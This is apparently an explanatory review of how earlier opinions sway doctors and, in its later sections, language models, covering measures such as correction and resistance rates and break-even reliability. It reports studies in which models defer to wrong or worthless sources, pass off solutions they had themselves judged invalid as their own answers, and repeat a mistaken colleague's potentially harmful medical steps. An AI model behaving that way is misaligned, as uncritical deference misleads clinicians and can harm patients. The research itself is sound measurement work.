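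The earlier diagnosis also drew doctors away from correct answers. When a doctor's first-round answer matched the experts' reference diagnosis, seeing a more severe earlier diagnosis made the doctor 1.96 times as likely to raise their own. When the first-round answer was wrong, the ratio was 1.46. This difference doesn't show that correct doctors were easier to sway, because the confidence intervals overlap. Doctors who are right the first time may also rarely raise their diagnosis unaided, so even a doubling could be a small absolute change.

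The trial measures how strongly an earlier diagnosis influences a doctor, but it can't establish whether seeing earlier diagnoses does more harm than good overall. The diagnosis shown always differed from the doctor's own first answer, so whenever the doctor had been right, it was wrong, and switching to it introduced an error. In ordinary practice, many first opinions would match what the second doctor already thinks.

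The size of the influence may also differ outside the trial. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, speculates in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effects were large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. But AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports that the researchers thought they might have underestimated the influence. Some doctors may have kept notes from the first round, and people may be less open to influence in a test than at work.

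A much smaller experiment tested whether an opinion that contained no information would still move readers. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, recruited 12 radiologists at a conference, half of them mammography specialists. Each radiologist read 12 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Before each one, the radiologist saw a percentage that a computer had picked at random, but believed it was another radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer. The radiologist then gave an initial estimate, looked at the mammogram for up to 60 seconds (in some trials only a fifth of a second) and gave a final estimate.

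The radiologists' initial estimates correlated with the random numbers at 0.68. That was reasonable, since they had no other information before they saw the image. But in their final estimates, they did no better than chance at identifying which mammograms showed cancer. Branch and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the radiologists' was 0.46.

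A second study, with 15 other radiologists, tested whether the images were simply too hard to read. The radiologists' AUC was 0.48 when they saw a random number first and 0.71 when they saw a blank instead, so they could read the images moderately well without the number.

Branch and colleagues conclude that an earlier estimate can override the evidence in an image. The drop in accuracy is evidence of a strong influence, but there is too little data to show that the radiologists ignored the images completely. In the second study, the presence of cancer raised the final estimate by 0.5 percentage points after a random number and by 9.2 points after a blank, with standard errors of 4.6 and 5.8 points. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A random number also adds noise to the final estimates, which lowers the AUC even if the image has as much influence as before. Branch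 and colleagues call the result a proof of principle and expect the effect to be weaker under most conditions.

### Second readers at work

Data from a Scottish breast screening service suggest that second readers respond to who gave the first opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 examinations from 2015 to 2020. Two readers assessed every examination, and a third arbitrated if they disagreed. The second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion and name.

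De Vries and colleagues measured each pair's agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was 0.58. Agreement tended to be higher when the first reader was more experienced than the second. The correlation between kappa and the gap in experience was −0.395, so the gap accounts for about 16% of the variation between pairs.

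Skill alone would not produce this pattern, because a novice and an expert who read independently should agree equally often whichever of them goes first. The order mattered here, which suggests less experienced second readers looked at the first opinion and followed it. This is an inference, since the records don't show who looked at the first opinion.

The researchers found no link between a pair's agreement and the number of cancers it detected. This is weak reassurance, because the readers detected only 712 cancers, about nine for each of the 81 pairs, so a real difference between pairs would be hard to see. The analysis also left out interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Suppose the first reader misses a cancer and the second follows that opinion. The two agree, so no arbiter looks at the mammogram, and the woman's next invitation comes three years later.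 If doctors diagnose her cancer before then, the study doesn't count it.

Junior readers seem to follow senior ones in the Scottish data, and an audit at a British hospital suggests that senior readers may also follow junior ones. *Trainee radiologist reports as a source of confirmation bias in radiology* (Nanapragasam, Bhatnagar and Birchall, 2018) examined the 100 most recent cases that the hospital's neuroradiology service had discussed at its meetings on reporting errors. Trainees drafted 18% of the service's reports for a consultant to check, and consultants wrote the rest alone. The trainee-drafted reports made up 52% of the erroneous ones. Per report, they contained about five times as many known errors as the reports consultants wrote alone.

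Nanapragasam and colleagues think the draft probably biases the consultant who checks it, but the audit can't isolate that effect. Out-of-hours scans made up 18% of the service's work but 36% of the erroneous reports, and trainees may have drafted many of those. The higher out-of-hours error rate can't be the whole explanation, because trainees drafted 52 of the 100 erroneous reports. Even if they had drafted every out-of-hours report and no others, it would account for only 36.

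Other explanations are harder to rule out. Trainees may have drafted reports on more urgent or more complicated scans. Staff may also have been more likely to bring trainees' mistakes to a meeting, because those cases are useful for teaching. Consultants may spend less time on a scan that already has a report, in which case the draft would affect their reading without persuading them. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to give consultants the same scans with and without the drafts.

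Ly and colleagues' much larger study of US veterans' hospitals found that doctors tested less for lung clots when the triage nurse had mentioned heart failure. It compared visits to the same doctor, so differences in how often doctors test can't explain the result. The reduced testing may have delayed diagnosis. In the raw counts for patients with no earlier clot diagnosis, doctors diagnosed a clot within 30 days of 43 visits where the nurse had mentioned heart failure, but they found only 2 of those 43 clots (5%) during the emergency visit itself. Without the mention, they found 231 of 1,081 (21%) during the visit.

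These counts are based on the assumption that a clot diagnosed within 30 days was already there when the patient came in. The patients with the mention also differed somewhat from the others. In the previous year, 43.6% of them had been in hospital for heart failure, against 25.5% of the others, and fewer had a fast pulse, which is a sign of a clot. The results changed little when the researchers adjusted for such differences or compared matched patients. But the researchers could not see everything the doctors saw, such as swollen legs, and they don't know whether the later diagnoses harmed anyone. They also think anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

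### Why second readers might follow

An earlier opinion could make a reader stop searching too soon. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the tendency to find one abnormality that seems to explain the case and stop looking for others. "Premature closure" means accepting a first impression as the final diagnosis without checking it. If a trainee's draft describes a small stroke, the consultant may confirm the stroke and miss an aneurysm elsewhere in the scan. Nanapragasam and colleagues suggest that a draft can cause inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because their attention is on something else.

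Hurried reading doesn't seem to explain the results of the mammography experiment, though. The radiologists often took less time than they had, but neither the time available nor the time they took significantly affected their final estimates in the trials with a random number.

A reader may also look for evidence that supports the earlier opinion and neglect evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Ly and colleagues' data fit this explanation. When the triage line mentioned heart failure, doctors ordered a BNP test in 78.0% of visits instead of 71.1%, and ordered fewer tests for clots. A low BNP counts against heart failure, as it does in the opening case, so ordering the test is not biased in itself. The risk is that a doctor tests only the first explanation, since a patient with heart failure can have a high BNP and a clot as well.

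Social deference is another possible cause. A newly qualified reader who can see a senior colleague's name next to an opinion may be reluctant to contradict it. The Scottish results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if junior readers followed senior ones only because they expected them to be right. Deference to rank can't explain the trainee audit, because the consultants outranked the people whose reports they were checking. If drafts did cause those errors, it's more likely that the consultants cut their search short or looked for confirmation of the draft.

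Readers may also weigh the consequences of a mistake. In the dermatopathology trial, a more severe first diagnosis influenced readers somewhat more than a less severe one, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Elmore told MDedge that this fits doctors' concern about missing something. A doctor who thinks a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary operation might choose a more severe diagnosis after seeing a colleague's opinion, even if it only slightly raised the doctor's estimate of the probability of melanoma.

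### Bias or sensible weighting

All these doctors moved, or appear to have moved, towards an earlier opinion. Whether they were anchored by the earlier opinion or gave it sensible weight depends on how often it was right and how much they could have learned from the evidence alone.

The opinions shown to doctors in the dermatopathology trial were much less reliable than they seemed. *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022), a related study by several of the same researchers, found that a single experienced dermatopathologist matched the reference diagnosis on similar biopsies 65.3% of the time. If the trial's doctors were right equally often in the first round, the trial's design made the diagnosis they saw in the second round wrong at least 65% of the time. In ordinary practice, a colleague's diagnosis would be right about 65% of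 the time. The trial would therefore have misled even doctors who gave a colleague's opinion the weight it normally deserves.

The same objection applies to the random numbers. Radiologists who believed that a colleague had estimated an 80% chance of cancer had good reason to raise their own estimates, and they could not have known that the number was worthless. Branch and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists would probably have paid little attention to it if they had thought it came from a novice. But the radiologists seem to have given the image too little weight after seeing the number, since the same radiologists could learn something from the image when they had no number.

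The triage study comes closer to showing an overreaction, because Ly and colleagues could check real notes against later diagnoses. Testing for clots fell by about a third, probably more than the risk of a clot did. But testing needn't fall in proportion to risk. A doctor who tests only above some risk threshold may stop testing many patients after a small drop in risk, if they were only just above it. The evidence therefore favours anchoring, but the doctors' response may have been partly reasonable.

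The Scottish readers may well have been following someone with better judgment. If experienced readers are more accurate, a novice who sees an expert's opinion should give it considerable weight. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as second readers who can see the first opinion and learn from it. An earlier report may also contain facts that the second reader needs. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic who was not part of the dermatopathology trial, gave MDedge this reason for deciding case by case whether to read the first report. More than 60% of the doctors in the trial said they preferred having that report.

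Deferring to the first reader can make the second reader more accurate but the second reading less useful to everyone else. The Scottish service sends a case to an arbiter only when its two readers disagree, so a second reader who adopts the first opinion removes a chance to catch an error. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. Some of those cases would have wasted the arbiter's time, but others might have contained a cancer that only one reader had seen.

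Deference also makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Kerr and colleagues compared groups of three dermatopathologists who read independently with groups in which the second reader saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both. The combined diagnoses were about equally accurate in both kinds of group, but when they were wrong, all three readers agreed 29.9% of the time in the groups that saw earlier opinions and 19.0% in the independent groups. Third readers were also more confident when they agreed with both predecessors, even when the diagnosis was wrong. For one biopsy that the reference panel placed in class V, the most severe, 2 of 16 groups that saw earlier opinions agreed unanimously on class III.

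## Measuring how far a supplied opinion moves a model

The influence of an earlier opinion is easier to measure in an AI model than in a doctor. A doctor who rereads a case may remember it, which is why the dermatopathology trial left at least 12 months between rounds. A model keeps nothing from one test conversation to the next, so a researcher can give it the same case hundreds of times and change only the opinion.

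### The three-condition test

The basic test compares a model's answers to three versions of the same case. Suppose, for example, that a scan later confirmed a clot in the lungs of the patient from the opening chart.

1. The researcher deletes the triage line and asks the model for the most likely diagnosis.
2. The researcher puts a correct opinion, "likely pulmonary embolism", where the triage line was and asks the same question.
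3. The researcher puts a wrong opinion, "likely heart failure", in the same place and asks again.

The test results, their order, the wording of the question, the model's settings and the job title of the person who wrote the line all stay the same. The researcher runs each version many times in new conversations, then repeats this with many other cases. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 61 published case records. The models read each case by itself, with an expert's reasoning, and with the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the diagnosis.

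Repeating each question matters because a model's answers vary from run to run, and a lucky guess in a single run looks like knowledge, which can distort the result. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 open-weight models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a scripted group of other models had unanimously given an answer. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, they estimate that about 12% of the models' right answers were lucky guesses. When the group was wrong, the models gave up 14.7% of the right answers they had kept against a single wrong peer and 73.4% of those they had not kept against one.

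The no-opinion version has to match the other two in every other way. If the opinion arrives after the model has answered, the researcher must also ask the model to answer again without one, because a second request can change the answer by itself. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested this on questions that a model had first got wrong. When the model saw only its own wrong conclusion, it switched to the right answer 29.6% of the time. When it also saw a short note giving the right answer, it switched 43.9% of the time. The note therefore added about 14 points, but a researcher with no baseline would credit it with all 43.9. When the model saw its full wrong reasoning as well as the conclusion, the rates were 8.5% without the note and 23.3% with it, so the note added about 15 points even though the raw rate was about half as high.

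### Correction, resistance and the break-even point

The correction rate is the share of a model's initially wrong answers that it corrects after receiving a correct opinion. The resistance rate is the share of its initially right answers that it keeps after receiving a wrong one. Hussain and Nielbo call these Receptivity and Resistance.

Both rates depend on the questions as well as the model. On MMLU, the models Hussain and Nielbo tested averaged a correction rate of 59.6% and a resistance rate of 74.9%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the averages were 94.3% and 17.8%. A model that doesn't know a fact and can't work it out has good reason to accept someone else's answer, so the low resistance rate on SimpleQA isn't necessarily a fault.

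The two rates and the model's accuracy on its own determine whether seeing opinions helps. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 cases right alone. It corrects 60% of its errors when it sees a right opinion and loses 20% of its right answers when it sees a wrong opinion. For simplicity, suppose also that right opinions never spoil a right answer and wrong opinions never correct a wrong one.

- If every opinion is right, the model keeps its 70 right answers and corrects 18 of its 30 errors, for a total of 88.
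- If every opinion is wrong, it loses 14 of its 70 right answers and ends with 56.

If a share r of the opinions is right, and this doesn't depend on whether the model is right, the expected number of right answers is

88r + 56(1 − r) = 56 + 32r

The model's score with opinions equals its score without them, 70, when r is 14/32, or 43.75%. Seeing opinions therefore helps only when more than about 44% of them are right. If 80% are right, the score rises to 81.6, and if only 30% are right, it falls to 65.6.

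The break-even point, the accuracy above which a person's opinions improve the model's answers, is well below the model's own accuracy of 70%. This is because the model accepts most of the right opinions that would correct its mistakes and rejects most of the wrong ones.

A supplied opinion helps a model less when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model alone is right on 70 of 100 cases and the person is right on 80. If their errors are independent, the person is right on 24 of the model's 30 errors, and the model corrects 14.4 of them on average. The person is also wrong on 14 of the cases the model had right, which makes the model lose 2.8 right answers, so its final score is 81.6. If their errors overlap so that the person is right on only 14 of the model's 30 errors, the model corrects 8.4. The person is then wrong on only 4 of the cases the model had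 right, so the model loses 0.8 right answers and its final score is 77.6.

### Why the source's reliability is not enough

Kawada and Kellis prove a general version of this result. Let G be a model's accuracy with no opinion, P⁺ its accuracy with a correct opinion and P⁻ its accuracy with a wrong one. If the source is right with probability r, the model's accuracy is rP⁺ + (1 − r)P⁻. Setting this equal to G gives the break-even reliability:

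(G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

In the example, this threshold is (0.70 − 0.56) / (0.88 − 0.56), or 0.4375. By the theorem, a model that does better with correct opinions than with wrong ones gains from a source more reliable than this and loses from a less reliable one. The theorem assumes that the model responds in the same way however reliable the source is. This is realistic for a medical chart, which rarely records how often its authors are right.

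The break-even point changes with the difficulty of the case. The table below keeps the correction rate at 60% and the resistance rate at 80%, and varies only how often the model is right on its own.

| Cases | Right alone | With correct opinions | With wrong opinions | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 76% | 86% |
| Medium | 70% | 88% | 56% | 44% |
| Hard | 30% | 72% | 24% | 12.5% |

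Suppose a nurse is right 70% of the time on all three kinds of case. The nurse's opinions raise the model's accuracy on hard cases from 30% to 57.6% but lower it on easy cases from 95% to 91.4%, so always reading the nurse's notes or never reading them would lose accuracy on some cases. The best rule compares the nurse's reliability with the break-even point for each case, which requires estimating how likely the model is to be right alone.

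Kawada and Kellis tested whether real models behave like this. They gave nine open-weight models multi-step arithmetic problems and had each model answer each problem 48 times without help to measure how often it could solve it. They then showed the model a proposed answer from either a user or a software tool. Some proposed answers were near misses, wrong but close to the truth.

A near miss raised the models' accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they almost never solved alone, but cut it from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they usually solved alone. In every model, the break-even reliability was below zero on some problems, so even a source that always gave near misses would help on them. The highest break-even reliability ranged from 0.68 to 1.48 across models. A value above 1 means that even a source that was always right would lower the model's accuracy.

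Kawada and Kellis conclude that no rule based only on the source is optimal for any of the nine models, but such a rule can lose little accuracy. When the source was right 80% of the time, always showing the model the proposed answer lost 0 to 9.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the best rule, while never showing it lost 18 to 35 points. For an assistant that can't estimate its own chance of being right, reading a fairly reliable person's opinions is a much better default than ignoring them.

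An ideal reasoner could never expect to lose accuracy by seeing an opinion, because it could ignore a useless one. The models lost accuracy partly because they discarded too much of their initial information. Bayes' rule multiplies a model's initial odds by the strength of the new evidence, leaving the initial odds intact. Kawada and Kellis found that the models first shrank their initial odds toward even, as if raising them to a power between 0.20 and 0.65. At a power of 0.4, a model that initially favoured its own answer over the proposed one by 100 to 1 would treat those odds as about 6 to 1 before accounting for the source. All nine models shrank their odds more when the proposed answer came from a tool than from a user.

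### Comparing a model with an ideal observer

Correction and resistance rates depend only on whether the model changes its answer. An opinion that lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 55% has moved it a long way, even though its answer stays the same. Measuring that movement requires the model's confidence before and after it sees the opinion, and a standard for how far it should have moved.

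Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how far advice moves a model, mainly using Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They asked it which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. A second message then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had answered the same question. The researchers had invented this adviser, whose answer matched Gemma's, contradicted it or was hidden. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer. This gave 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after rescaling them to match its actual accuracy more closely.

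Their ideal observer starts with Gemma's initial confidence and applies Bayes' rule, using the adviser's stated accuracy. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses option A. The ideal confidence in B is then

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

An ideal observer's confidence would therefore fall by 17 points. The overweighting ratio is the observed change divided by the ideal change. It is 0 if the model ignores the advice, 1 if it responds ideally and more than 1 if it overreacts.

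When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and about 1.1 for supporting advice. At 2.58, its confidence in the example would fall 43 points, to 37%, and it would switch to A. With a 70% accurate adviser, an ideal observer would switch only if its initial confidence were below 70%, but Gemma switched more often than not when its initial confidence was below about 96%. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below 77%.

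Gemma changed its answer after 85.0% of opposing advice when its first answer was hidden, but after only 39.2% when it could see that answer. Seeing the answer did not make Gemma better at weighing advice, though. It made Gemma about 21 points too confident even without advice, and after the researchers subtracted this boost, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0. The overconfidence and the overreaction to opposing advice partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when that answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible.

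*BASIL* (2025), which also compares models with Bayes' rule, reports a similar case of two errors partly offsetting each other. Some models moved too little in response to evidence, and social pressure from a user usually brought them closer to the correct probability. A model can therefore come close to the correct probability for bad reasons, and fixing only one of two opposite errors may make its answers worse.

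Gemma's adviser was another model, so the ratios may not apply to a doctor's opinion. The calculation also treats the adviser's errors as independent of Gemma's, even though Gemma was told that both models had the same training data. Two such models would probably share many errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent models. The ratio of 1.1 for supporting advice may therefore understate how much Gemma overreacted to it. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight, but a small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

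The ratio is also hard to use when the ideal change is close to zero. If an adviser is no better than a coin toss, an ideal observer doesn't change its estimate, so any change by the model makes the ratio infinite. A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring both changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and subtracting the ideal change from the observed one instead of dividing by it. Subtraction works because evidence that multiplies the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

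In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) used this measure on three small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions, and ran each question up to 500 times with and without it. The average change in the log-odds of the suggested answer was roughly the same whether the model initially gave that answer a 10% or a 90% probability. Bayes' rule also produces a change that doesn't depend on the starting probability, but the size of the models' change depended little on how good the source was. When the sentence said "my dog" instead of "a professor", the log-odds still rose by at least 2 in the Qwen and Gemma models. A rise of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.

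Guo and colleagues then told these two models how often the source was right. The ideal change in log-odds is 5.89 higher for a source that is right 95% of the time than for one that is right 5% of the time, a factor of about 360 in the odds. The observed difference was 1.46 in Qwen (a factor of about 4) and 0.40 in Gemma (a factor of 1.5). Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when they were told that the source was never right.

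These models are far weaker than today's best, but the result shows a problem with any test that uses only one level of source reliability. A model can react too strongly to poor sources and still respond too little to the difference between poor and good ones. Researchers can detect this only by varying the source's stated accuracy.

### The slope on a supplied number

When the opinion is a number, such as a risk estimate, a researcher can change it and measure how much the model's answer changes for each point of change in the supplied number. This slope is 0 if the model ignores the number and 1 if it copies it. If the model takes a weighted average of its own estimate and the supplied one, the slope is the weight on the supplied estimate.

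*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) measured this slope using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a mechanical ventilator. The model, Qwen3-8B, estimated each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within the next 24 hours. The prompt included an earlier risk estimate, which the researchers set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% while keeping the patient's data the same.

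Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's own estimate by 26 points on average. The slope was 0.305, meaning the model's estimate rose about 3 points for every 10-point rise in the earlier one. In a separate test on the risk of needing drugs to support blood pressure, the same change moved the model's estimate by 24 points.

The ideal slope in this experiment was probably close to zero. The assessments were made in the first 24 hours of intensive care, and each came with a summary of all measurements from the previous 24 hours, so an earlier assessment would have relied on data the model already had. The prompt also gave no reasons for the earlier number. In the ejection fraction example, a weight of about 0.3, like Qwen's slope, was right only when the doctor and the AI shared no evidence.

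The prompt presented the earlier estimate as the model's own, not a person's, and this could matter a great deal. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when they attributed the answer to a different model. A nurse's estimate of 90% could therefore have more or less influence than the same number presented as the model's own. It could also deserve more influence, because the nurse may have seen something that isn't in the data.

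Qwen was also very poor at this task, with an AUC of 0.545 when it saw no earlier assessment (guessing gives 0.5). A model with such weak evidence of its own may depend more on whatever else is in the prompt, so a better clinical model might have a smaller slope. Still, this dependence made Qwen's estimates much less accurate when the supplied number was misleading. Counting the outcome as 100% if the patient needed a ventilator and 0% otherwise, Qwen's estimates were off by an average of 33 points when the supplied 10% or 90% was closer to the correct outcome and 59 points when it was closer to the wrong one.

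Zeng and Zhang also gave Qwen its real earlier assessments instead of invented ones. Seeing them increased its error in 46.2% of cases and reduced it in 30.3%. The researchers then tried two prompts meant to prevent the added error. One told the model to assess the current evidence before looking at the earlier assessment, and the other warned that the earlier assessment might be inaccurate, outdated or too confident. Each prompt reduced the pull by less than 1.5 points, but neither made the estimates more accurate, and the warning increased the average error by 0.39 points. A plausible reason is that a general warning doesn't identify which earlier assessments are wrong.

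Their other method, Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU), uses the patient's measurements to decide when to count an earlier assessment. It needs one estimate made without the earlier assessment and one made with it. It also checks seven measurements, including oxygen saturation and breathing rate, for meaningful changes since the previous assessment. Each measurement counts as +1 if the patient got worse, −1 if the patient improved and 0 if little changed. EVLU uses the estimate made with the earlier assessment only if the total is at least 2 in either direction and the earlier assessment moved the estimate in the same direction. Otherwise it uses the estimate made without it.

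Suppose Qwen estimates a risk of 40% from the current data alone and 55% when the input also includes its earlier assessment. If the patient's oxygen saturation has fallen and their breathing has become much faster, with no other changes, the total is +2 and EVLU keeps the 55%. If only the oxygen saturation has changed, EVLU goes back to 40%.

Among the estimates that the earlier assessment made better or worse, EVLU reduced the share made worse from 60.4% to 46.9%. Keeping the same number of changes at random left the share at 60.4%, so the measurements helped identify the better changes. But EVLU used the earlier assessment in only 5.6% of cases, and on average its estimates in this experiment were no more accurate than those made without one. EVLU might be more useful with a person's opinion, which can contain information that the data lack, but a rule that requires support from the data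 would also reject a nurse's opinion based on something the monitors missed.

### When a correct answer is only an echo

A model can get a case right by copying a correct opinion. A model that copied every opinion would have a correction rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero. A high correction rate alone therefore isn't evidence that an opinion helped the model to reason.

Lopez and colleagues gave models an expert's list of possible diagnoses. The models' own lists then included the correct diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often, but the expert's list had already contained it. The researchers say the gain probably reflects both better reasoning and echoing, and that the two are difficult to separate.

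Asking a model whether it agrees with an opinion is not enough to measure the opinion's influence, because the model's judgment of an answer may have no effect on whether it uses that answer. Kawada and Kellis gave 12 models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. In one task the models judged the proposed solution, and in another they solved the puzzle with the proposed solution in view. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution in the judging task, then gave those same solutions as its own answers in the solving task.

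A better test for echoing is to give the model a person's observations without the conclusion. If a note containing only "both legs swollen, six admissions for heart failure last year" improves the model's diagnosis as much as the same note with "likely heart failure" added, the model can use the evidence. If the diagnosis improves only when the note includes the conclusion, echoing is the more likely explanation.

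### Tests that contain only wrong opinions

Many tests of deference show models only wrong opinions. A model that ignored people completely would get a perfect score on such a test, and a prompt that made a model ignore people more often would look like an improvement.

Hussain and Nielbo tested six prompting methods with both wrong and correct answers from a scripted group. On MMLU, an existing method called Reflection raised the resistance rate by 7.9 points but lowered the correction rate by 15.3. They also wrote a prompt that told models to decide on the merits and to change their answer only for a reason they could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered correction by 10.7. The only method that improved both rates was having the models work through the question before answering, and it did so only in subjects such as mathematics, where they could often derive the answer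 themselves.

The same trade-off appears in recent commercial models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggestions that contradicted their initial answers. Half of the suggestions corrected an error, and the other half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a credible source such as a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively.

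A test in which users made only wrong suggestions would probably make Opus 5 look far better. But if it adopted only 27% of the credible source's suggestions, it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones, even assuming it rejected every wrong one. Sonnet 5 has the opposite problem, since it must have adopted at least 96% of the credible source's wrong suggestions.

Some tests report only how often a hint changes the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), hints moved 12 reasoning models to the suggested option at average rates between 20.2% and 44.6%. Because these rates count a switch whether or not the model's original answer was right, they show which models are easier to move but not which ones respond sensibly.

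Even with both kinds of opinion, a model that weighs them correctly will usually have a resistance rate below 100%. Suppose a model is 70% confident in one of two options, and a person who is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its own option should fall to 21%, so it should switch. If the person is wrong this time, the switch lowers the model's resistance rate even though it was the right decision. Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the support available to the model at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. That is fair for a single case, but outcomes still matter over many cases, because researchers can use them to check whether the model's estimates of people's reliability are correct.

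How far a wrong opinion moves a model also depends on whether the model tends to make the same mistake. Kawada and Kellis found the wrong answer each model most often gave on its own, then presented it to that model as someone else's answer. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own typical error 65.4% of the time, but accepted comparable wrong answers it had never given only 6.4% of the time. A test with arbitrary wrong opinions could therefore make a model seem very resistant, even if it would accept most of the mistakes it shares with doctors.

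### Matching the real rate of correct opinions

Accuracy depends on the share of opinions that are right, so a test with the wrong share can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose both models get 70 of 100 cases right on their own. The responsive model, from the earlier example, has a correction rate of 60% and a resistance rate of 80%. The cautious model has a correction rate of 20% and a resistance rate of 95%.

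| Share of opinions that are right | Responsive model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 50% | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| 65% | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| 90% | 84.8 | 75.1 |

The cautious model scores more than 10 points higher in a test with only wrong opinions, but almost 10 points lower in a hospital where 90% of the notes are right. Even a test with equal numbers of right and wrong opinions represents a source that is right only half the time. The dermatopathology trial had a similar problem with human readers.

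If the real share of wrong opinions is unknown, or differs between hospitals, a researcher can report the model's accuracy with no opinion, with correct opinions and with wrong ones. Each hospital can then use its own error rate to calculate the accuracy it should expect. This calculation assumes that people are wrong as often on cases that are easy for the model as on cases that are hard for it. A test with real notes would avoid that assumption, but the researcher would no longer control which cases came with a wrong opinion, and would need many more cases to measure the resistance rate.

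## What language models do with a clinician's reasoning

A doctor who asks for a second opinion often supplies more than a conclusion. The chart may list the diagnoses the doctor is considering, the reasons for each and the tests the doctor wants next. Lopez and colleagues used this kind of material in their three-condition test on 61 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine between January 2024 and January 2026.

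### A colleague's list and plan

The researchers cut each published case off before the doctors' discussion. They built the expert's reasoning from that discussion, using the diagnoses the doctors had considered, including the right one, and the tests that led to it. To create a mistaken colleague, they deleted the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the tests with steps an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

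They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. They ran each configuration on every case 20 times per condition. The prompt was to give three to seven diagnoses, and to do its own analysis rather than mimic the clinician.

The models' answers moved towards the clinician's anyway. The share of answers with at least three diagnoses from the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Reasoning that real clinicians had written about six other cases had an even larger effect on GPT-4o, raising the share of its answers with at least three of their diagnoses from 8.3% to 79.4%.

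The mistaken colleague's list lowered the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, compared with the gain of 20.4 points from the expert's list. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 17.2 for Llama 3.3 70B, 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning, and almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro.

By the break-even formula, the average model would gain from a colleague's list if more than about 21% of such lists contained the right diagnosis (5.4 divided by 25.8). But a model can score higher on this measure by repeating the colleague's list, and a doctor also cares which diagnosis comes first. On the stricter measure of whether the right diagnosis came first, the expert's list still helped all 21 configurations, and the mistaken colleague's list significantly harmed 13.

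A loss of 5.4 points may understate the danger of a mistaken colleague. This colleague left out the right diagnosis but never argued against it, so a model lost it only when the other entries displaced it. A colleague who wrote "not a pulmonary embolism" might do more damage. Some models may also have been trained on the published cases, which would have helped them keep the right answer.

### Harmful next steps

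Clinicians rated 246 of the mistaken colleague's suggestions as potentially harmful, using a World Health Organization scale that runs from mild harm to death. The table shows the share of these suggestions that appeared in at least one of a model's 20 answers. The last column instead shows the share that appeared in more than half of them.

| Potential harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | Average of 21 configurations | Average, in most answers |
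|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% | 41.0% | 9.7% |
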